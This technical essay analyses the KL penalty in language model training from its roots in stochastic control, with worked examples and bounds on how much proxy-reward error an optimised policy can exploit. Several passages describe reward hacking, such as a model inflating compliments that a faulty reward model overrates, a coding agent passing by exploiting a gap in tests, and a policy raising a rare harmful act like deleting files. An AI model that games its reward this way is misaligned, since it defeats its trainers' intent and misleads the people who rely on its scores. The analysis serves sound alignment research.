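Because commitment is delayed, exploitation can be hard for an observer to detect early on. In a variation on Kappen's example, suppose the proxy overrates the upper slit by exactly λ. A controlled particle starting from the midline then goes through the upper slit 73% of the time instead of 50%. Yet the push at the midline is only 0.46/T, where T is the time left. With ten units of time left, the push is 0.046, while noise typically moves the particle by about 1 in a single unit of time.

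### A linear error and a steady offset

The next example is an original calculation, as are its extensions below, except where a source is named. Replace the three-position vent with a damper, a flap in an air duct, whose angle x can vary continuously. A spring pulls it towards zero, turbulence shakes it, and a motor can push it:

dx = −θx dt + u dt + σ dω,

where dω is a random kick with variance dt. The room is equally comfortable at every angle, so the true reward is flat and can be set to zero. A faulty sensor nevertheless adds a proxy error of cx per unit of time. The motor pays βu²/(2σ²) for effort, and the aim is the highest long-run average of proxy reward minus effort.

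1. Let g be that average, and let w(x) measure how much better it is to start from x than from zero. The Bellman equation for a long-run average is

 g = max over u of { cx − βu²/(2σ²) + (u − θx) w′(x) + ½σ² w″(x) }.

 The last two terms give the expected change in w due to the motion and the noise.

2. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = σ²w′(x)/β. Substituting this back leaves

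 g = cx + σ²w′(x)²/(2β) − θx w′(x) + ½σ² w″(x).

3. Try a straight line, w(x) = ax. The equation becomes g = (c − θa)x + σ²a²/(2β). The left side does not depend on x, so a must equal c/θ.

4. The optimal push is therefore u\* = cσ²/(βθ), the same at every angle. The average angle settles where the push balances the spring, at u\*/θ = cσ²/(βθ²).

The slope c/θ is the total gain from turning the damper by one extra unit. The extra unit gains c per unit of time at first, and the gain fades at rate θ as the spring pulls the damper back.

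With c = 1, σ = 1, θ = 0.5 and β = 2, the push is 1 and the offset is 2. The exploited error is also 2 per unit of time, and the effort cost is half that. The controller moves the angle's mean from 0 to 2 and leaves its variance at 1. Doubling β would halve the offset and cut the divergence to a quarter.

du Buisson and Touchette (2022), in *Dynamical large deviations of linear diffusions*, provide an independent check. They study how systems of this type come to have unusual time averages without any controller, and they describe the fluctuations with an "effective process" that has the same noise and an altered drift. Applying their equations to the damper, with a tilt of c/β, adds exactly cσ²/(βθ) to the drift. The controlled damper thus moves as an uncontrolled one would during a rare, long spell of leaning to one side.

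When the designer fixes β, the penalty per nat, a noisier system has a larger offset. If the designer instead fixes the weight on control effort, R = β/σ², the offset is c/(Rθ²), which does not depend on the noise. Kappen points out that this independence holds generally for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

### Without a restoring force

The offset contains θ squared because a weaker spring has two effects. The same push moves the damper further, and each displacement lasts longer, so a harder push is worthwhile. At θ = 0.05 the offset is already 200.

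At θ = 0 there is no steady offset. A displacement lasts until the end of the run, so with a time limit of T, the slope of the value function at time t is c(T − t). The push is cσ²(T − t)/β, and the average final angle is cσ²T²/(2β). With the numbers above and T = 10, the push starts at 5 and the damper ends at 25 on average, if it can turn that far in the duct. The table instead gives the average angle over a whole run that starts at zero.

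| Length of run, T | With a spring, θ = 0.5 | Without a spring, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.41 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 1.94 | 1,667 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 166,667 |

The effort cost is the same in both columns. It limits how hard the controller pushes the damper, but it limits the damper's position only when the reference has a restoring force. With a spring, holding the damper at an angle takes constant effort, which keeps adding to the divergence. Without a spring, moving the damper takes effort but holding it at the new angle does not, because a freely wandering reference is as likely to stay near a distant point as near its starting point.

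### An error that grows with the square

Restore the spring, and let the sensor overrate the damper by ½kx² per unit of time, so that a large angle in either direction raises the score. Steps 1 and 2 carry over with ½kx² in place of cx. A straight line no longer solves the equation, but w(x) = ½px² does if the terms in x² cancel:

σ²p²/β − 2θp + k = 0.

The relevant solution is p = (β/σ²)[θ − √(θ² − kσ²/β)], because the other root makes the controlled system unstable. The optimal push, σ²px/β, always points away from the centre. It partly cancels the spring, leaving a net pull toward the centre at rate √(θ² − kσ²/β).

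The square root is real only if β is at least kσ²/θ². With k = 1, σ = 1 and θ = 0.5, this threshold is 4.

| β | Remaining pull | Variance of the angle | Exploited error | Nats per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no control | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 0.085 |
| 4.1 | 0.08 | 6.40 | 2.70 | 0.57 |
| 4.01 | 0.025 | 20.0 | 9.51 | 2.26 |

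A designer who lowered β from 16 to 5 would see little cause for concern, but lowering it from 4.1 to 4.01, a change of about 2%, more than triples the exploited error. At β = 4 the equation still has a solution, but the controller cancels the spring completely and the damper wanders without settling.

Below the threshold, the proxy grows without bound, as a constant push shows. A push u holds the damper at an average angle of u/θ, which raises the proxy by ku²/(2θ²) at an effort cost of βu²/(2σ²). If β is less than kσ²/θ², the gain exceeds the cost for every nonzero push, and the difference grows with the size of the push, so there is no optimal push. A linear error never has this problem because the u² cost eventually exceeds a gain that grows only with u. If the error grows faster than x², no β is large enough to prevent this, and the case belongs with heavy-tailed errors.

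A time limit postpones the runaway. With s units of time left, p obeys a Riccati equation, a differential equation with a squared unknown:

dp/ds = k − 2θp + σ²p²/β.

Above the threshold, p levels off as s increases. Below it, p follows a tangent curve and becomes infinite when s reaches [π/2 + arctan(θ/ω)]/ω, where ω = √(kσ²/β − θ²). For the damper, this happens at about 37 units of time when β = 3.9, 9.1 when β = 3 and 4.7 when β = 2. Yet β = 2 limited the offset from a linear error to 2 indefinitely. A value of β that works over short runs can therefore fail completely when the controller plans further ahead.

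Control theorists call this behaviour finite escape. *Social Optimum of a Linear Quadratic Collective Choice Model under Congestion* (2024) guarantees a solution to its Riccati equation only for horizons shorter than the escape time. *Coordinated Mean-Field Control for Systemic Risk* (2025) finds the same tangent curve when a stability condition fails, and concludes that no control then has a finite cost.

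Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, considers controllers that minimise (1/γ) ln E[exp(γC)], where C is the total cost. A positive γ gives extra weight to bad outcomes and a negative γ to good ones. The KL-penalised optimum has the same form with γ = −1/β, so lowering β makes the controller rely more on favourable noise. The runaway corresponds to what Moehle calls "euphoric breakdown", the point at which a negative γ sends this objective to minus infinity. Moehle calls the equivalent for positive γ "neurotic breakdown".

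*On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the pessimist's threshold for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The risk parameter times the noise variance must stay below a limit that depends on the costs. The damper's condition has the same form, since σ²/β must be at most θ²/k. Both are special cases of a condition on the exponential moment of the error.

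The 2019 paper also notes that the threshold disappears if the dynamics are bounded. Real dampers have stops and real motors have a maximum force, so nothing becomes infinite in practice, but the error may still be large. If the motor's limit is 3 and β is 2, holding that force keeps the damper at an average angle of 6 and raises the expected error from 0.5 to 18.5. In that case the hardware limits the error, and the effort cost has almost no effect.

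### Restoring force from the true reward

The example was a hard case because its true reward was flat. If people in the room mind when the damper is off centre, the true reward might be −½mx² per unit of time, and the proxy includes both that loss and the error. With the quadratic error, only the difference k − m matters, so the threshold falls to (k − m)σ²/θ². It vanishes if m ≥ k, meaning that the true reward curves downwards at least as sharply as the error curves upwards.

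With the linear error, the same steps give an offset of

cσ²/(βθ² + mσ²).

For m = 1 and the earlier numbers, the final offset is 0.67 instead of 2. Without a spring, it is still finite and equals c/m, the angle at which the proxy is highest. In that case β affects only how quickly the controller reaches that angle.

A bounded offset can still cancel the benefit of control. With the spring back in place and m = 1, the controller reduces the variance of the angle from 1 to 0.58, but it holds the damper off centre by 0.67. As a result, the people in the room get an expected reward of −0.51 per unit of time, slightly worse than the −0.50 they would get with the motor off.

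## How the control formulation became the KL penalty in language model training

Like the damper, a language model has passive dynamics. At each step it picks the next token, a word or piece of a word, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Researchers who wanted to steer the model with a reward could use these probabilities as the reference policy, and they took the penalty for departing from it directly from control theory.

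### From melodies to human preferences

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues cite Todorov and Kappen and call their method KL-control. They started with a recurrent neural network that had learned to write melodies from data. Its melodies lacked structure, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They warned that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and therefore froze a copy of the original network and penalised the network in training for diverging from it. They maximised E[r]/c − KL(π‖π0), where r is the reward and the constant c corresponds to β.

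The same paper compares this with a simpler scheme that rewards each token for being likely under the frozen copy. The difference becomes clear when we split the KL charge in two:

−KL(π‖π0) = E[ln π0] + H(π), where H(π) = −E[ln π].

The first term is the simpler scheme. The second is the entropy of the policy, which increases as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Without the entropy term, the optimal policy always plays the single best note.

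Language models came next. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed Jaques in using a KL constraint, but they replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model, a network that learns from human choices which of four texts people prefer. They trained GPT-2, a model from OpenAI with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward in training was

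R(x, y) = U(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)].

Maximising R on average is the penalised problem of the earlier sections. This became the standard recipe for RLHF.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, as Kappen and colleagues had done for the optimal path distribution. The starting model is the prior and exp(U/β) is the evidence. They argue that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, which would be a fault even if the reward were perfect, because the model could write only one thing. On their account, the KL term defines the distribution that training should aim for, and reinforcement learning is one way of approximating it.

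The Bayesian reading distinguishes a badly chosen target from a poor approximation to it. Proxy error is a fault in the target, so a better optimiser brings the model closer to the wrong posterior. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little help with choosing β, the number a designer worried about proxy error most needs.

The control vocabulary is still in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, has a section titled "RLHF as KL-Regularized Control".

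### The two problems side by side

| Control problem | Language model |
|---|---|
| State x | Prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Passive dynamics p(x′\|x) | Starting model's next-token probabilities |
| Controlled dynamics u(x′\|x) | Trained model's next-token probabilities |
| Terminal state | End of the text |
| Total state cost of a path | −U/β, due when the text ends |
| Effort at one step | KL divergence between the two next-token distributions |
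| Desirability z(x) | Average of exp(U/β) over the ways the starting model might finish the text |
| Desirability of the starting state | Normalising sum Z for the prompt |

Todorov had to assume that the controller could freely choose the probabilities of the next states. This assumption holds exactly for text. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so choosing the token probabilities means choosing the next-state probabilities. Jaques and colleagues point out that this is why their equations contain no transition probabilities for the environment.

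Suppose, for example, that the starting model opens one answer in five with a compliment to the user, and that half its answers are correct with or without the compliment. The reward model gives one point for a correct answer and, wrongly, one more for the compliment. Let β be 1. After a plain opening, the desirability is ½e + ½ = 1.86. After a compliment, it is e times as large, or 5.05. The normalising sum is 0.8 × 1.86 + 0.2 × 5.05 = 2.50, so the optimal probability of opening with a compliment is 0.2 × 5.05/2.50 = 0.40.

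The error doubles the share of compliments, although the reward arrives only at the end of the text. The share of correct answers also rises, from 50% to 73%. The opening and the rest of the text each contribute 0.11 nats of divergence, and the total of 0.22 does not separate the useful half from the wasted half.

The problem is still hard to solve, even though the fit is exact. Todorov could compute z for a map of the internet, but the number of possible texts is astronomically larger, so nobody solves the linear equation for a language model. Training instead estimates the effect of each token from samples. A network also has a limited number of parameters and may be unable to represent the tilted policy, in which case training can only approximate it.

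### Agents in a random environment

Many language models now act as agents that run programs or search the web between stretches of writing. The agent chooses the search query but not the page that comes back. Bušić and Meyn raised the same difficulty with the example of the car in bad weather.

The penalty itself survives unchanged. The probability of a whole run is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies once the action is given, so they cancel in the log ratio:

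KL(runs under π ‖ runs under π0) = E_π[ Σ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s)) ],

where the sum runs over the states s in which the agent acts. A program can therefore compute the charge from the agent's own tokens and leave out the text that its tools return.

The optimal policy does change, because the agent cannot tilt the environment's responses. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a solution that works backwards from the end of the run. In the present notation, with r for the immediate reward, it is

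Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] and V(s) = β ln Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The equation takes an average of exponentials over the agent's own actions, which favours the best of them. It takes an ordinary average over the environment's responses, because the agent cannot choose them. If we write z for exp(V/β), the ordinary average becomes a geometric mean of z, so the equation is no longer linear in z.

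Suppose a coding agent can submit its program now for a proxy reward of 1, or rerun an unreliable test that gives 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The starting model does each equally often, and β is 1. Under the formula for pure text, the rerun is worth ln(½e³ + ½) = 2.36, as though the agent could influence the test, and the agent chooses it 80% of the time. The correct value is the average reward, 1.5, and the agent should choose the rerun 62% of the time. Training on sampled runs avoids this mistake automatically because the environment generates the test results.

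### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the KL term. One, which concerns proxy error directly, is that the term keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model was trained on texts that the starting model wrote, and its scores on very different texts are unreliable. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy's texts depart from those data. The factor depends on the χ² divergence, which gives more weight than KL does to texts that have become much more likely, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small factor.

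Retraining the reward model on human judgements of the policy's latest texts is another way to keep those texts within the range it was trained on. In one version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting these judgements and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

Besides limiting the exploitation of proxy error, the KL penalty was meant to keep text fluent and varied. In the story tasks, people judged only the style of a continuation, and the designers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Because the reward left out these qualities by design, removing the penalty would have changed the task as well as weakened a safeguard.

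The penalty can also make training more stable. It is separate from the limit built into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used. PPO limits how far one round of updates can usefully move the policy from the version that wrote the samples. Many small moves can add up to a large one, so this limit cannot replace a penalty on distance from the starting model. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, call PPO's handling of the KL constraint ad hoc. They derive an alternative that, like Jaques's, learns the value of each token with the KL term built in. This method matched PPO on the penalised objective in summarisation and dialogue, so the ad hoc treatment seems to have done little harm there.

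### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the exact divergence between two models over whole texts, because the sum runs over every possible text, so programs estimate it from the tokens the policy writes. Let ρ be the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimators, K1, K2 and K3, are in use. The table applies them to the coin from the first section, with a fair reference and a policy that lands heads three times in four. The true divergence is 0.131 nats, and its derivative with respect to the probability of heads is 1.10.

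| Estimator | If heads | If tails | Average | Standard deviation | Slope through the reward | Slope through the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 = −ln ρ | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0.131 | 0.476 | 1.10 | 0 |
| K2 = ½(ln ρ)² | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.122 | 0.068 | −0.16 | 1.10 |
| K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ | 0.072 | 0.307 | 0.131 | 0.102 | −0.23 | 1.33 |

K1 is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single token. K3 has the same average but varies much less, which is why it is popular. But training follows the slope of the penalty rather than its value, and the last two columns show that a good estimate of the value can give a bad slope.

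The slope depends on where a programmer puts the estimate. If the estimate is subtracted from the reward, the algorithm treats it as a number and makes tokens with a high net reward more likely. If it is added to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, the software differentiates it as a formula. But the software treats the samples as fixed, although a different policy would have drawn different samples. Because of this omission, K1's slope through the loss averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found implementations that differentiate the estimate this way in several open-source projects and papers.

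Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because for this coin its slope has the wrong sign and the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. Putting K3 in the loss instead gives the slope of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried. With K1 in the loss, it was often unstable. The other two arrangements were stable, and K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. The experiments therefore support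 the ranking better than any claim about which type of question benefits more.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that scores several answers to the same question against one another, nevertheless uses k3 in the loss. Two reports that give the same β may therefore describe different restraints.

For a single token, using K2 as a loss gives the correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that this property fails when the samples come from an older version of the policy. Over a whole text, an early token also affects how far later tokens diverge. Differentiating each token's estimate separately misses this effect, and Tang and Munos describe the result as a partial gradient at best.

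Many programs also clip the log ratio of a sampled text, replacing any value above a threshold τ with τ. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces the noise from rare, extreme samples but changes the objective, and that drawing more samples doesn't remove this change. This matters for proxy error because clipping caps the penalty for the largest departures from the reference policy, which the penalty should discourage most. A policy that always writes a text with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ would normally incur a penalty of 46β. With τ = 5 the penalty is 5β, and it is the same for any rarer text.

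### Adjusting β by feedback

Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for the other. They had scaled the reward to a standard deviation of one under the starting model, so each nat of KL divergence lowered the objective by only 0.03 to 0.1 standard deviations of reward. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of one text over another by about 22,000 if the first scores one standard deviation higher.

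For other experiments a fixed price proved awkward, because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence K:

β_next = β × (1 + 0.1e), where e = (measured KL − K)/K, kept between −0.2 and 0.2.

This is itself a feedback controller. β rises when the policy's measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below, so β settles only when the two are equal. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 for positive ones. Both are averages over prompts, so the divergence on a particular prompt could be much larger.

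The rule eventually corrects for a change in the scale of the reward, but slowly. In the thermostat example from the first section, a target of 0.30 nats corresponds to β = 1. If someone multiplies the proxy by ten, β must rise to 10 to meet the same target. Because β can grow by at most 2% per update, this takes at least 117 updates, even if the policy always reaches its optimum immediately. After 81 updates, the vent still points at the sensor more than half the time.

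A target that is too high causes a different problem. For that vent, no policy that tilts towards the proxy diverges by more than 2.30 nats. If the designers set a target of 3 nats, the rule would cut β by 2% at every update indefinitely, and the vent would end up pointing permanently at the sensor. A cap of 3 nats would also permit that outcome, but the feedback rule promotes it by removing the penalty that discourages it.

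Later work adapts β at a finer scale. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, normally with the same β for every pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets β separately for each pair and reports better results on chatbot benchmarks.

### A reference that moves

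Sequence Tutor and Ziegler's work keep the reference policy fixed throughout training. Other methods replace it with the current policy from time to time. Jaques and colleagues drew on an algorithm from Rawlik's group that replaces it at every iteration, but they kept the reference fixed to preserve what the network had learned from data.

Whether the reference is fixed or reset determines what the penalty can limit. Rawlik and colleagues prove that if the reference is reset after each round of optimisation, the expected cost never rises from one round to the next. They conjecture that the policy converges to the lowest-cost actions that the original reference allowed. If so, the penalty affects how fast the policy converges but not what it converges to.

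Each reset followed by full optimisation multiplies the tilted policy's probabilities by exp(U/β) again, so n rounds with penalty coefficient β are equivalent to one round with coefficient β/n. For the thermostat at β = 2, the vent points at the sensor 19% of the time after one round, 67% after five and 96% after ten. In the tenth round the policy moves only 0.005 nats from its latest reference, but it is now 2.07 nats from the original, so an engineer who monitored only the current penalty would not see how far the policy had moved in total.

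*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a moving reference to train agents. Training runs in phases, and the KL term in each phase penalizes divergence from the policy at the start of that phase. The trainer also measures the divergence in the opposite direction after every update. This design can keep each phase stable, but it places no fixed penalty on the total distance from the first model.

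### Keeping or dropping the term with checked rewards

In much recent language model training, a program computes the reward. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). One argument for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy's outputs within the range of the reward model's training data. That argument is weaker for RLVR because the checker has no training data.

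Practice is divided on whether to use a KL penalty. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes one as commonly added to keep the policy from drifting too far from the reference model. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) includes the penalty in his account of GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He also reports that Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues argued in 2025 for dropping it because they considered it unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

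Experiments by Shah and colleagues give both sides some support. When the model trained on its own fresh samples, lower values of β led to higher scores. But large training runs often update the model while slightly older versions are still producing samples. With such delays, training without a KL term was unstable in some runs, and adding a small one (β = 0.005) stabilised it. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. These results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tasks in which the checker was nearly always right, so they are weak evidence about the penalty's value when the checker is easy to fool.

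Another option is to keep the KL penalty but vary its strength by token. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) lowers the penalty on tokens where the starting model was uncertain and keeps it high where that model was confident. This worked better than the uniform penalty on addition problems. It does not help where the starting model is confidently wrong, because the penalty for correcting it is highest there.

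With pass-or-fail rewards, even a small β matters more than its size suggests. If the starting model passes with probability A, the tilted policy has odds of passing equal to A/(1 − A) × exp(1/β). With A = 0.2, the pass rate is 40% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.23. At β = 0.05, the tilted policy fails only about once in a hundred million attempts. The penalty then hardly limits the score, but it still determines which passing answers the model gives. Without it, a policy that repeats one passing answer scores as well as a policy that gives a thousand different ones. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the starting model restricted to passing answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

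This matters when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 19% of the starting model's programs are correct and another 1% pass by exploiting a gap in the tests. The restricted model then exploits the gap in 5% of its answers. A policy that always exploits the gap also gets a perfect score, so without a penalty the objective rates the two equally. With any positive β, the objective favors the restricted model, which diverges from the reference by 1.61 nats, compared with 4.61 for the policy that always exploits the gap.

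Dymetman doubts that real training finds the restricted model. A network that cannot represent it exactly can only approximate it, and a low β favours the approximation that passes most often, however few answers it uses. He compares two approximations in an example with five possible outputs. One passes 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions, while the other passes 98% of the time but gives the same output in 88% of cases. His formula favours the second when β is below about 0.064. He offers this as an explanation of why models trained with RLVR succeed more often on the first attempt than the models they started from, but sometimes solve fewer problems over many attempts.

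## How much proxy error a given divergence lets a policy exploit

In the example of the faulty tests, we knew what share of the reference model's answers used the exploit, so we could work out how often the optimised model would use it. Designers seldom know where a proxy's errors are, so they need a limit on exploited error that holds wherever the errors occur. The solution to the penalised problem gives such a limit.

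### An inequality for every policy

The tilted policy maximises E[U] − β KL, and the maximum is β ln Z. This result holds for any function in place of U, including the error e. Imagine a controller that seeks only error and pays β per nat. The best it can achieve is β ln E₀[exp(e/β)], where E₀ is an average under the reference. No real policy π can beat that controller at its own game, so

E_π[e] ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + β ln E₀[exp(e/β)].

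Probability theorists know the general result as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Since V = U − e, it also puts a floor under the true reward:

E_π[V] ≥ { E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0) } − β ln E₀[exp(e/β)].

The expression in braces is the penalised proxy objective, which engineers can estimate during training. The last term depends on the error, the reference and β, but not on the policy. The inequality therefore holds for a half-trained policy or one from a failed run, as well as for the optimal policy.

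For the thermostat at β = 1, the penalised objective is −1.09 and the last term is ln(0.9 + 0.1e⁴) = 1.85. Subtracting the second from the first gives a floor of −2.94 on the true reward, which is actually −1.98. At β = 2 the floor rises to −2.25, and the true reward is −1.82.

The guarantee weakens as its last term grows. For the damper with a quadratic error, that term becomes infinite over a long enough run when β is below 4, which is the runaway found earlier. For a heavy-tailed error, it is infinite at every β.

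### The penalty as insurance

If the average of exp(e/β) under the reference is at most one, the last term is zero or negative, so the true reward is at least the penalised objective. Subtracting β KL from the proxy score therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true reward for any error that meets this condition.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe this as a game. An agent chooses a policy, and an imagined adversary then picks a change to the reward from a limited set. With a KL penalty, the set contains every error that meets the condition above, and an agent that maximises the penalised objective also maximises its worst-case reward over that set.

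For a given policy, the adversary's best choice is e = β ln(π/π0), which is positive for outcomes that the policy makes more likely than π0 does. For the tilted policy, this error is U − β ln Z, so the true reward is β ln Z for every outcome. In the thermostat example at β = 1, the adversary would make the sensor overrate the middle of the room by 0.09 and the sensor position by 1.09, and underrate the window by 1.91. Every position would then have a true reward of −1.09, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Brekelmans and colleagues relate this indifference to the equilibrium of the game. The real sensor's error of 4 lies outside the set, so the floor had to drop by a further 1.85.

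A larger β enlarges the set. As β grows without limit, the set expands to include every error whose average under the reference is below zero. As β approaches zero, it shrinks to errors that are never positive. Brekelmans and colleagues stress that the set grows with β because plots in earlier work had suggested that stronger regularisation might make a policy less robust.

The idea of an adversary limited by KL divergence also has a history in economics and robust control. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study a decision-maker who fears that the model of the world is wrong. Here the adversary changes the probabilities instead of the rewards, and relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, limits the change. If an adversary pays β per nat to move a distribution p, the worst average reward it can produce is

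min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) } = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies this formula to a designer who is uncertain about an answer's reward. If the designer's belief is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the pessimistic reward is m − s²/(2β). With s = 1 and β = 0.5, that is one point below the mean. This deduction depends on how uncertain the reward is, whereas the KL penalty on the policy depends on how far the policy has moved. According to the paper, the two coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal.

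*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes a control problem that penalizes both a controller and an adversary. The controller proposes transition probabilities, and the adversary can replace them with others at a penalty of 1/α per nat of divergence. The controller's own penalty becomes a Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL. The adversary grows stronger as α rises, and at α = 1 it exactly undoes the controller's work, so the system follows its passive dynamics. In the limit α → 0 the adversary has no influence, and the problem reduces to Todorov's original one, with the ordinary KL penalty. That penalty therefore includes no such allowance for a mistaken model of the dynamics.

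### A fixed budget of nats

Suppose the designer caps the divergence at K. The inequality holds for every positive β, including values not used in training, so we can choose the β that gives the lowest limit.

To do so we need to know something about the error's tails. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every t,

ln E₀[exp(t(e − E₀[e]))] ≤ σ²t²/2.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so the condition requires tails no heavier than that distribution's. Subtract E₀[e] from both sides of the central inequality and write t for 1/β. The result is

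exploited error ≤ K/t + σ²t/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

exploited error ≤ σ√(2K).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same bound for the reward. If the error lies within a range of width M, a standard result known as Hoeffding's lemma allows σ = M/2, and the limit becomes

exploited error ≤ M√(K/2).

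Wahi derives this second form using Pinsker's inequality, under which a KL divergence of K nats can change the probability of any event by at most √(K/2).

The thermostat's error has a range of 4, and its tilted policy at β = 1 diverges by 0.30 nats, so the limit is 1.55, about twice the actual exploited error of 0.79. The damper with a linear error reaches the sub-Gaussian limit exactly. With the earlier numbers, a long run of length T diverges by about T/2 nats, and the total error under the reference is normal with variance about 4T. The limit is then √(4T) × √T = 2T, or 2 per unit of time, which equals the exploited error we calculated from the Bellman equation.

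Because the range bound grows with the square root of K, the first nats permit the most error. A budget of 0.01 nats allows an exploited error of 7% of M, while raising the budget from 1 nat to 1.01 adds only 0.35% of M. At K = 2 the bound equals M, and beyond that it adds nothing to what the range implies. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats, so for whole texts the range bound is often uninformative. The sub-Gaussian bound can still be useful there if large errors are rare enough to make σ much smaller than M. Many reward models have no M anyway, because, as Mroueh points out, they usually end in a linear layer, whose output is unbounded.

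For somewhat heavier tails, similar to those of an exponential distribution, Mroueh gives the limit as σ√(2K) + cK for some scale c. When the divergence K is large, the limit therefore grows roughly in proportion to K.

If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_V, the same theorem limits its gain to at most σ_V√(2K), and Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed such a limit. Cutting the budget K to a quarter halves the limit on exploited error, but it also halves the limit on true gain, so the ratio between the two limits stays the same. Improving that ratio requires a proxy whose errors vary less relative to the true reward.

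### Raising the probability of a rare act

For some errors the average matters less than the frequency of one particular act, such as deleting a user's files. Suppose the reference does this with probability q and the optimised policy with probability p. Sorting all outcomes into "the act" and "anything else" cannot increase the divergence, so

K ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Separate out the terms that contain q. The remaining terms, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), are never below −ln 2, and (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)] is never negative. Dropping the latter leaves K ≥ p ln(1/q) − ln 2, or

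p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

When q is one in a million and K is 10 nats, the formula gives 0.77. Solving the original inequality exactly gives 0.76, so the policy can perform the act up to about three times in four. The table gives exact solutions for other budgets.

| Budget K (nats) | Highest p if q is one in a million | Highest p if q is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
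| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 14 | 100% | 70% |

With a KL divergence of one nat from the reference, a policy can perform an act nearly one time in ten that the reference performs one time in a million. Making the act a thousand times rarer under the reference lowers this limit only a little, because the limit depends on the logarithm of q, the act's probability under the reference.

The tilted policy reaches these maxima if the proxy gives the act a bonus and scores everything else equally, because all of the divergence then comes from making the act more likely. In most language model training, much of the divergence comes from changes in style and content. But an engineer who sees only the total of 10 nats cannot tell which has happened.

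### From a price to a budget

A designer who sets a price instead of a cap would like to know how far the policy will move. The tilted policy does at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, which has zero divergence. Therefore

β KL ≤ E_π[U] − E₀[U].

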